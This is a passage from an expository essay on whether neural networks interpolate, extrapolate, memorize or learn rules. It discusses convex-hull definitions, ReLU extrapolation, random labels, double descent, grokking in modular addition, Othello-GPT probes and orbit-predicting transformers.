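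The comparison at 16 dimensions is more informative because only about half the test images were inside the hull. If the hull marked the limit of what the networks could do, they would have done much worse on the other half. Instead, the distance from a test image to the nearest training image reliably predicted errors. Networks were likely to misclassify images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and to classify close ones correctly even outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore rejects the hull as a criterion, but still describes the networks as interpolating, since their accuracy falls with distance from the data.

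That last step is questionable. Blurred and badly written digits are far from most examples, but people find them harder to read too. The distances also come from the network's own last layer, so if the network misclassifies a digit, it may place that digit somewhere odd. The distance would then partly reflect the error it is supposed to explain. The result shows that these networks are more reliable on familiar inputs, but a system that had learned a rule might be too.

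### If every prediction is extrapolation

Under the hull definition, the claim that "neural networks can only interpolate" is false of nearly every network that works on images. But extrapolating in this sense is no evidence that the networks understand anything, because the nearest-neighbour method can do it too. That method only stores and compares examples, yet it correctly classifies many photographs that lie outside the hull.

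Critics who say that networks merely interpolate must mean something else, such as that networks succeed only near their training data. This might well be true, but testing it requires a measure of nearness chosen in advance. Otherwise a critic could count any input the network handles correctly as near and any other input as far. The choice of measure also matters because an input can be near the training data in one respect and far from it in another. A photograph of a boat on a trailer may be close to the training photographs pixel by pixel, and a classifier that relies on water to recognize boats may still misclassify it.

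### What networks do far from their data

Theory can sometimes predict what a network will do far from its training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs outside the support of the training distribution, using networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind of unit. A ReLU takes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs *r*(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line.

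Three such units are enough to fit the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3 exactly:

*f*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + 2*r*(*x* − 1) + 2*r*(*x* − 2)

For example, at *x* = 3 the units contribute 3, 4 and 2, which add up to 9. Between 0 and 3 the network is never wrong by more than 0.25. But all three units are on once *x* passes 2, so from there the output is 5*x* − 6 however large *x* gets.

| *x* | Network | *x*² |
|---|---|---|
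| −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 |
| 100 | 494 | 10,000 |

Every unit is off for negative inputs, so the network returns 0 for all of them, and what it learned about the square of 3 doesn't help it compute the square of −3.

I built this network by hand, and adding a unit 2*r*(*x* − *k*) for every whole number *k* from 3 to 999 would make its output follow *x*² just as closely up to 1,000. The output of every ReLU network must eventually become a straight line, but that doesn't determine how soon. Xu and colleagues showed that training doesn't put useful bends where there are no data.

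Their theorem covers two-layer networks under an idealized form of training, in which the network is infinitely wide and each adjustment is infinitely small. Along any direction away from the origin, the network's predictions approach a straight line. The upper bound on the remaining difference in slope is inversely proportional to distance, so it falls to a tenth at ten times the distance. The researchers then trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, so the predictions became nearly straight almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

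A network that continues in a straight line outside its training data can be right there if the true function is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, their idealized network learns a linear function everywhere, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin. In one dimension, the data must include both positive and negative numbers. For example, if the task is to return the input unchanged, a single unit *r*(*x*) is correct for every positive number but returns 0 for −5, so positive examples alone can't rule it out. Under the conditions of the theorem, the two examples 1 and −1 are enough for the network to learn the task for every number, including a million.

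When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or kept some inputs on one side of zero, the errors outside the data were much larger. This resembles Marcus's experiment with even numbers, in which the last binary digit was always 0. The theorem doesn't cover his older kind of network, but it also had a simple function to learn and no examples in one direction. Xu and colleagues draw a similar lesson about shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background, and the network may make errors on those.

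A network's design can also supply the right shape. In further experiments, networks extrapolated well when their units computed something similar to the target function. Two-layer networks of squaring units could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer ones couldn't, because repeated squaring gives higher powers. For the falling stone, it would be enough to give the network *t*² as input instead of *t*. The distance is then 4.9 times the input, and a network that has learned this linear function gives 313.6 metres at 8 seconds.

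Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links, sometimes succeed on graphs much larger than those in training. For example, one can find the shortest route to a town by adding the length of each road into the town to the shortest distance found so far to that road's other end, then keeping the smallest total. Addition is linear, so the network can learn it in a form that extrapolates. If the designer builds in the step that keeps the smallest total, the network has little to learn besides the addition. They found that networks with suitable built-in steps predicted well on graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths.

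Extrapolation of this kind is real, but the designer deserves some of the credit, because a person who chooses *t*² as the input already knows something important about falling stones. Before treating such a success as evidence that the network understands its task, we have to ask how much of the answer the designer supplied.

### The novelty horizon

None of these results shows where a language model must fail. Transformers have other parts besides ReLUs, and text has no obvious direction in which one can keep moving away from the training data. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) nevertheless uses the convex hull to draw such a limit, the "novelty horizon". A task lies beyond a model's horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or information from after the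 training data end. The paper predicts that performance will decline smoothly inside the horizon and collapse suddenly outside it.

They tested this with a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to write programs that would generate realistic measurements of the circuit, once given only the nominal voltages and currents and once given the full experimental procedure. They compared the results with real measurements. With the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, the level at which the diodes' behaviour becomes important, and the data contained far too many extreme values. They conclude that language models cannot extrapolate beyond the horizon.

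The test doesn't use the hull. Checking whether a task lies outside the hull requires a way to represent tasks as points. Kimuya and colleagues mention "an appropriate vector space" but don't choose one, and they assert that the experiment is outside the hull without calculating whether it is. Once the points are given, the calculation is quite practical. Barbiero and colleagues describe a standard method for checking membership without constructing the whole hull.

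Choosing a space would not fix the argument. Balestriero and colleagues' results suggest that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every new task would be outside the hull, including the routine summaries and code completion that Kimuya and colleagues think models can do safely. With only eight dimensions, nearly every task might be inside. The prediction of sudden collapse also conflicts with the closest available evidence. The performance of Bonnasse-Gahot's image classifiers did not drop suddenly at the edge of the hull, and the outputs of ReLU networks follow nearly straight lines outside the training data, with errors that grow gradually.

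Networks don't have to produce weighted averages of their training examples, so they may be able to reproduce the real measurements even if, as Kimuya and colleagues plausibly argue, no weighted average of texts about resistors, diodes and noise could. The three-unit network above, fitted to outputs between 0 and 9, returns 14 at *x* = 4, which no average of numbers in that range can equal. A language model that writes a program is even less restricted, since the program can calculate numbers that appear in no training text.

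The experiment can't show which of the three conditions caused a failure, because the authors say that the circuit meets all of them at once. When GPT-5.2 received only the voltages and currents, it wasn't told that the circuit contained diodes, so its failure to simulate them isn't evidence about extrapolation. There is also some doubt about which model the authors used, because they date their version of GPT-5.2 to March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5.

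The program that generated the data calculated each resistance by dividing the voltage by the current. When Kimuya and colleagues compared the recorded resistances with voltage divided by current, the two typically differed by only 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> ohms in the generated data, which is the computer's rounding error, and by about 0.006 ohms in the real data. They treat the near-perfect match as a violation of physics, but a student who filled in the resistance column with a spreadsheet formula would get the same result. The comparison is a good way to detect data that nobody measured, and they are right that such data can't replace an experiment, but it doesn't show a limit on what the model can infer.

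They also say that larger models, more training data or better prompts could never carry a language model across the horizon. Anyone who claims that a model has crossed it must show that its developers changed the design fundamentally, for instance by adding a causal model of the world. If an ordinary language model later simulated the circuit correctly, a defender of this view could reply that the task must have been inside the horizon all along.

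A fair test would fix the representation in advance, calculate which tasks fall outside the hull, and compare them with tasks inside it that are equally far from the nearest training example. Bonnasse-Gahot could do something close to this because the training images were available. Nobody outside OpenAI can do it for GPT-5.2, because the company hasn't published the training data.

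## Training models from scratch, where the data are known

Researchers who train a model themselves know every example it has seen, so they know which test questions are new. They can also change one thing about the data, such as the labels, and train the same network again. If they invented the task, they may also know the best score a model could get by using only the task's underlying rule.

Suppose an artificial language has 1,000 equally likely sentences, and a model trains on 500 of them. A model that has learned only the grammar gives each sentence a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the trained model gives the training sentences a higher probability than that on average, it must have memorized something about them. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to an artificial grammar. Learning the grammar completely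 improves a model's score by 14.51 bits over a naive baseline, so any further improvement on training strings must come from memorization. Nobody can calculate this figure for English, because the true probabilities of English sentences are unknown.

### Random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They then trained the same networks again on the same photographs with random labels. Guessing the labels would be right 10 per cent of the time.

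| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the training settings to fit the random labels, which took at most a few times longer to fit than the real ones. But a network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels need not have stored the real ones, because the real labels contain patterns that make most of the storage unnecessary. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks learned the remaining pattern and stored the errors too. They still fitted every label, and their test accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted labels rose.

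Regularization, which means techniques that discourage complicated solutions, does not seem to be what normally prevents memorization, though it is the usual explanation. The figures in the table come from training without the standard techniques, and adding one of them, weight decay, which keeps parameters small, raised the Inception network's test accuracy only to 86.03 per cent.

### Double descent

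Fitting wrong labels does the most harm when a network is barely large enough to fit every training example. As networks trained on partly mislabelled data get larger, test error first falls, then rises to a peak near this size, and then falls again. According to *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026), Belkin and colleagues named this "double descent". Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in many tasks and types of network, both as models grow and as a single model trains for longer.

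Linear regression shows what causes the peak. Suppose we fit *p* parameters by least squares to *n* = 100 training examples, with independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance and a random error of variance *σ*² in each label. If several settings of the parameters fit exactly, we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. On average, the label errors add *σ*²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) to the squared error on new examples if *p* is below 99, and *σ*²*n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* is above 101.

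| Parameters | Error added by the noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0*σ*² |
| 90 | 10*σ*² |
| 98 | 98*σ*² |
| 110 | 11*σ*² |
| 200 | 1.0*σ*² |
| 1,000 | 0.11*σ*² |

With 100 parameters, exactly one setting fits the data, and it often needs huge values to reproduce the errors. With 1,000, infinitely many settings fit, and the smallest of them spreads the errors thinly, as in benign overfitting. (The table leaves out the error from estimating the true pattern badly, which can also depend on the number of parameters.)

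Later work has made double descent look less strange. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues for plotting test error against an effective number of parameters instead of the raw count. The effective number measures roughly how heavily predictions depend on individual training labels, and it stops increasing at the peak in test error. When it replaces the raw count, test error for decision trees, boosting and linear regression follows the ordinary U-shaped curve. Wilson also reproduces double descent in a linear model, and attributes the second fall in test error to larger models' preference for simpler solutions.

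*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) traces much of the peak to overconfidence in single networks. Cheng and Spiegel trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best possible prediction then gives each category a probability of one tenth, which yields a loss of 2.303. Near the peak, single networks had an average loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.0002. They also averaged the predictions of eight networks trained by a method that adds random noise at every step and favours small parameters. That average had a loss of 2.303, and its curve had no peak.

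This comparison changes the training method as well as the averaging. When they averaged ordinary networks instead, the results were less clear. With 20 per cent of labels random, averaging 32 networks removed the rise in error between two neighbouring widths, but with all labels random, a rise in loss remained after averaging 16.

Double descent shows that a model with more room to memorize doesn't always generalize worse. It is less relevant to current language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how these models improve with size. The version that occurs over training time also seems to depend on bad labels, since it disappeared in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) when the researchers removed them.

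### Whether larger models memorize instead of finding rules

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, argue that extra capacity does make models memorize. They trained four transformers on the sums and differences of single digits, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. Separately, they trained the same designs on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y".

| Parameters in the arithmetic model | Held-out problems: right answers in 40 attempts | Capitals recalled |
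|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 | 100% |

When Barron and White trained each model on both tasks at once, none solved a held-out problem. They conclude that small models have to learn the underlying structure because they can't store the answers, while larger models just store them.

The evidence for this is thin. The forty attempts were ten tries at each of four problems, so the test covers only one pair of digits. Barron and White checked each model every 250 steps, including on the held-out problems, and report its best result. Under the convex hull definition, the small model was interpolating, not extrapolating as they describe it, because 5 + 7 lies between 4 + 7 and 6 + 7, which were both in the training data. When they tried numbers up to 19, the small model got none of the additions right and fewer than 5 per cent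 of the subtractions. They accept that it had not learned a general procedure.

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with between 17 and 4,097 hidden units on addition modulo 113, in which numbers return to 0 after 112. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, with some of the answers wrong, and tested the networks on more than 3,800 others. Once a network was large enough to fit every training answer, including the wrong ones, making it larger never reduced test accuracy and often raised it, provided the training settings were suitable.

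Liu and Lu's test is much broader, and their result shows that larger models don't always memorize examples instead of learning rules. It doesn't explain why Barron and White's larger models failed. Too little training alone is unlikely to be the reason, because their largest model still got the held-out problems wrong after 1.5 million steps.

### Wrong answers stored beside the right rule

A network that memorizes a wrong answer may still compute part of the right one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums after replacing 5 per cent of the answers with wrong ones. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the right one, so correct addition couldn't produce any part of it.

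Du and colleagues scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced those answers and was also nearly perfect on new sums.

They then examined which answer each layer favoured. After the second-to-last layer, the network favoured the correct first digit on about half of the corrupted sums and the stored wrong digit on about a tenth. After the last layer, these figures were close to 0 and 100 per cent. Du and colleagues infer that the network computes the right answer and then replaces it. But adding only the thousands digits, without any carry, also gives the correct first digit about half the time, so the network may have computed only part of the sum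 by the second-to-last layer.

Their other task provides stronger evidence. The questions were about invented people and took two steps, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and again some of the training answers were wrong. When the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the network's middle layers, the model became worse at producing the wrong answers it had memorized. This would not have happened if the model simply looked up the stored answer to the whole question, so it had memorized these answers partly by building on the steps it used for reasoning. If this is common, there may be no clear way to say whether a given answer came from memory or from a rule.

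Liu and Lu found that a network trained on modular addition can contain the correct rule even when 80 per cent of its training answers are wrong. Their networks' ordinary outputs were badly corrupted, but keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's connections gave nearly perfect answers on new pairs of numbers. This is less surprising given that the true rule was still by far the most common pattern in the training data. About 1,280 of the 6,384 answers were right, and the other 5,100 or so were spread over 112 possible errors (one too high, two too high and so on), with only about 46 examples of each. By Freeborn's definition, though, the network would not understand modular addition, because it mostly could not use the rule inside it, even though the researchers could.

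Du and colleagues' network learned the rule before it stored the errors, but Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones in the earliest stage of training. Liu and Lu suggest this happened because they used the entire training set for every adjustment, which can give wrong answers a stronger influence at the start. They saw the same order with handwritten digits, so modular arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. The amount of noise doesn't seem to be the reason either, because their effect was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

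### Facts first learned by rote

A model can't work out who an invented person's mother is from a rule, so it has to store the fact. But it might store the fact in a form that is useless outside the original sentence. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this with made-up facts, including that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. They first trained a language model repeatedly on the two names in each pair, joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained it on some of the same pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Finally, they asked about the other pairs and used new wordings.

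For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one pass through 50 facts per relation, with a single wording, raised average accuracy on new wordings from 36 to 76 per cent. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. More repetition in the first phase helped. In a test with 100 invented authors and their books, accuracy on new wordings was 35 per cent after three passes of rote learning and 98 per cent after 20. After 20 passes, a single fact in the second phase was enough to reach 76 per cent.

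These results count against the view that repetition makes knowledge rigid. But Wu and colleagues didn't train their models from scratch. The models had already learned what a mother is, how questions work and how to translate between the languages, and only the facts were new. Once the second phase taught them what the symbol meant, they could use what they had learned before. A model without that earlier training might well have only been able to reproduce the original sentences. The result also concerns access to stored facts, so it doesn't show that rote learning helps a model find a rule.

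### Memorizers that seem to abstract

The order in which a model learns things can also look like evidence about how it learns. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, through its training. They compared the next words it predicted in phrases with verbs of giving ("sold it to the …") and verbs of motion ("walked to the …"). Its predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class did. With another pair of classes, both differences began to appear at the same time. Jian and Manning concluded that the model learns abstract categories before it learns how individual words are used. As a check, they built a simple counting model that learns each verb separately, and it showed the opposite order.

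Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that a counting model can produce either order. Their learner keeps a separate record for every verb, has no categories, and passes no information from one verb to another. It estimates the probability that a word *t* follows a verb as

(count of *t* after the verb + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

where *n* is the number of times it has seen the verb, *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary, and *k* controls how cautious it is. Suppose it knows 1,000 words and has seen "give" ten times, twice followed by "public". If *k* is 0.001, it now gives "public" a probability of 18 per cent. If *k* is 1, it gives "public" 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a word it has never seen there.

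In Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, individual verbs separated first in 98 per cent of runs with *k* at 0.1. With *k* at 1, the classes separated first in 70 per cent of runs and the individual verbs in 17 per cent. The difference comes from how they detected each change, using a method copied from Jian and Manning. The method counts the classes as separated when verbs are closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances. It counts individual verbs as separated only when the distances pass a fixed threshold. A cautious learner's distances are all tiny at first, so it usually passes the test for classes earlier.

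This shows only that the order of learning can't settle whether GPT-2 is a memorizer. A better test would use a word the model has hardly seen. In a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, children who had never heard the word "wug" could give its plural as "wugs". A learner with a separate record for each word couldn't do that, because its record for a new word would be empty.

### Longer strings and longer sums

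For a test of extrapolation, researchers often train a model on short inputs and test it on longer ones. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on inputs of length 8 to 32 and tested them up to length 256. For each task they tried three sizes of network, nine ways of representing the position of each symbol, and five random starts, which makes 135 networks. They counted a task as solved if at least one network scored above 90 per cent at every length, on a scale where guessing scores zero. By this standard the transformers solved six of the 16 tasks. The results included these:

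| Task | Solved up to length 256? |
|---|---|
| Say whether a string contains a 1 | Yes |
| Say whether most of the digits are 1s | Yes |
| Find an earlier copy of a symbol and report what followed it | Yes |
| Chain two or three such searches | No |
| Say whether the number of 1s is even | No |
| Add two binary numbers | No |

The solved tasks suit the way a transformer works. It can take an average over a whole string, and if most of the digits are 1s, the average is above one half at any length. An average helps much less in deciding whether the number of 1s is even, because changing any one digit reverses the answer. The networks couldn't fit the training data on that task, so their failure on longer strings isn't evidence about extrapolation in particular.

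The representation of position also mattered a great deal, and different tasks needed different representations. Because one success in 135 was enough, these results show that training can find a solution that works at greater lengths, but not that it usually does. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports average accuracy over 20 random starts, at about ten times the training length. Accuracy was 83 to 91 per cent on the majority task. On a task that requires looking up a given position in a list, it was 55 to 60 per cent with one design and 63 to 91 per cent with another.

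The choice of training examples matters too. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that slightly longer training strings can make up for having far fewer of them. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), models whose only training signal was the final outcome of each sequence did no better, or barely better, than chance on sequences twice as long as those in training.

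Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include every case of adding two digits with or without a carry, which is all one needs to add numbers of any length. The model got 92 per cent of the sums right. But when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007 instead of 49+07, the model got fewer than one in a thousand right.

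Showing the model the wider layout during training raised that to 44 per cent, but it still failed on real three-digit sums. In the training data, the hundreds digit of an answer was always 0 or 1, depending on whether there was a carry, and the model continued to treat it as a carry marker. Like Marcus's network, which had never seen a final 1, it had learned a rule that was reasonable given its examples. Extra examples aimed at this mistake helped a little, while the same number of repeated examples did not. Further examples that taught the model to combine the upper and lower digits of an answer helped more, raising accuracy to between 54 and 70 per cent on three kinds of three-digit sum. By then, however, Shintani's added examples had supplied much of what the model had failed to learn without them.

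These failures cast doubt on Barron and White's test with numbers up to 19. Two-digit numbers change the layout as well as the arithmetic, so a score of zero may partly reflect the layout. Shintani also shows that a random hold-out can be too easy. A table of single-digit additions with carries gives the correct answer to every missing sum if a fifth of the two-digit sums are held out, but to none if the training data leave out long chains of carries.

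### From small models to large ones

Houghton and Kapatsinski's learner is a counterexample to the claim that a learner needs abstraction to learn classes first, and it would remain one no matter how much language models grew. Claims about what networks tend to do are harder to extend to released language models. The studies of addition already have conflicting findings, and released models differ from all these networks in size, variety of data and training.

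Altabaa and colleagues compared small transformers directly with large language models by giving five released ones 17 of their tasks, each with instructions and three solved examples. The models had to answer without intermediate reasoning. The small transformers' results did not always predict the large models' results. None of the large models could reliably determine whether most of the digits in a sequence of length 128 were 1s, which small transformers had learned to do at twice that length. But at least one large model could determine whether two points in a graph were joined by a link, a task the small transformers had failed.

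The comparison isn't entirely fair to the released models, because the small networks were trained on up to 65,536 examples of a single task. It also required the released models to find the majority in a single pass, whereas people now let such models count step by step or write a one-line program to do it.

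## Looking inside models for rules and stored answers

A stored table and a rule can give identical answers to every question on a test, so researchers have to examine a network's internal calculations to find out which it is using. A network can also contain a rule that isn't apparent from its outputs, as Liu and Lu's networks did.

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number, called its activation. A probe is a second, usually much smaller model that a researcher trains to predict some fact about the input from these activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score

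*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

from the activations *h* and answers "yes" if the score is positive. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the information.

If a probe, a small model trained on a network's internal activations, can recover some piece of information, it doesn't follow that the network uses that information. Suppose a network tells boats from lorries by looking for water. The shape of the vehicle is still in the pixels, and probably in the first few layers, so a probe could learn to detect the shape even though the network's answer depends only on the water. A powerful probe might even learn to recognize boats by itself. To guard against this, researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network and compare the results.

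An intervention changes the activations while the input stays the same. If a researcher alters them until the probe detects the shape of a lorry, and the network still answers "boat", the network wasn't using the shape. Ablation, another kind of intervention, deletes part of the calculation. Du and colleagues used it to remove the information about Adam's mentor. Freeborn points out that people easily confuse evidence from probes, which mainly shows that information is present, with evidence from interventions, which shows that the network's behaviour depends on that information.

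### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, 55 + 71 is 13, the remainder when 126 is divided by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

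Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 per cent, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

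The rule the network learned treats numbers as rotations. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees. The full turn brings the hand back to where it started, and the remaining 60 degrees take it to 2, which is 9 + 5 modulo 12.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles *A* and *B* with formulas from school trigonometry. For 270 and 150 degrees they give

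cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer, with its own angle *C*, the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*). On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

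With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together. For 55 + 71, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, 13. The network avoids near-ties like this by using five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way around the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way around the others. The network adds the scores from all five. If the circles count equally, 13 scores 5, 14 scores −2.0, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

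Nanda and colleagues tested this description by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output increased its loss a lot, while keeping the five and removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The last layer reads the result along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting these raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

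They also tracked the rule during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

| Passes through the data | What happened inside the network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorized the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had memorized | Still low |
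| 9,400 to 14,000 | It lost the stored answers | Jumped to nearly 100% |

So the network had built the rule well before its test accuracy rose. Accuracy presumably lagged because what was left of the stored answers interfered on new pairs. Someone who judged the network by its test score after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorized.

Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, seems to have driven the change. Once a network fits every training pair, its errors barely change its parameters, but the penalty still pushes it towards solutions with smaller parameters. Here, the rule needed smaller parameters than thousands of separate answers did. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and in these experiments it didn't happen without weight decay or some other form of regularization, although Nanda and colleagues cite another group that argues it can happen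 without an explicit penalty. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and training and test loss fell together.

Other networks have learned the same kind of rule. Freeborn trained a two-layer transformer on 60 per cent of the pairs and found the same late jump, with the transformer's scores concentrated in a few frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained on the task with pictures in place of symbols. It grokked the task and also combined angles using the trigonometric formulas.

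This is strong evidence of generalization by a rule, but only within the training distribution. The test pairs were new combinations of the same 113 numbers, 0 to 112, and the network cannot take 113 as an input.

### A board inside a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc may change colour many times.

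Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares in order of play, without a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. They also trained a copy without the games that open at C5, which are a quarter of all possible games. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have been repeating games from its training data.

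Linear probes predicted the contents of a square wrongly at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Beckmann and Queloz describe a later study, led by Neel Nanda, in which linear probes became almost perfect when squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. These labels suit the task because they make the test for a legal move the same for both players. The linear probes' success also makes it less likely that the more complicated probes were computing the board state themselves.

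Li and colleagues then changed the board inside the network by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They repeated this in the later layers because the network partly restored the original board. If the network was using this board, its predictions should now fit the legal moves on the altered one. In 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Predictions made without the intervention had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. The network can't have memorized what to do in positions that no legal game could produce, and in 1,000 such positions, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

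Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic who compares the board inside the network to a jet stream in a computer model of the climate. An expert can find the jet stream in the model's numbers, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is easy to read, that the network seems to arrange neighbouring squares next to each other, and that changing the board changes the network's moves. The last reply is the strongest, and it shows that the board is more than a by-product. But changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast, so a causal role can't be enough for understanding.

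Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy. But Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that Othello-GPT also uses narrow rules for particular situations, such as a move at A4 when certain neighbouring squares are occupied, and that it relies less on the board near the end of a game.

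### Orbits without forces

Freeborn ranked Brahe, Kepler and Newton by how well they understood the planets, and neural networks can stop at similar levels of understanding. Freeborn built two networks that predict where Mars appears in the sky on a given date, using a few of Brahe's observations. The first fits curves to the planet's longitude and latitude over time. It reproduces the recorded positions and interpolates between them, but nothing in it corresponds to an orbit. Freeborn's claim that it also captures the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards is doubtful, because a loop lasts only about ten weeks and his data cover at most 22 dates.

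In the second network, Freeborn built in elliptical orbits and Kepler's rule for a planet's speed, and left the network to find the remaining numbers. It recovered a period of 687.05 days (the true value is about 687) and an eccentricity of 0.096 (the true value is 0.093). A circle has an eccentricity of 0. At 0.093, Mars's distance from the Sun varies by about 9 per cent either side of its average. The network learned from the data that the orbit isn't circular, but not that it is an ellipse, because he had built that in.

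In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. It predicted the forces badly, although a network that had already learned Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance, should have needed little further training. The formula the researchers found to describe its predictions did not resemble Newton's, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

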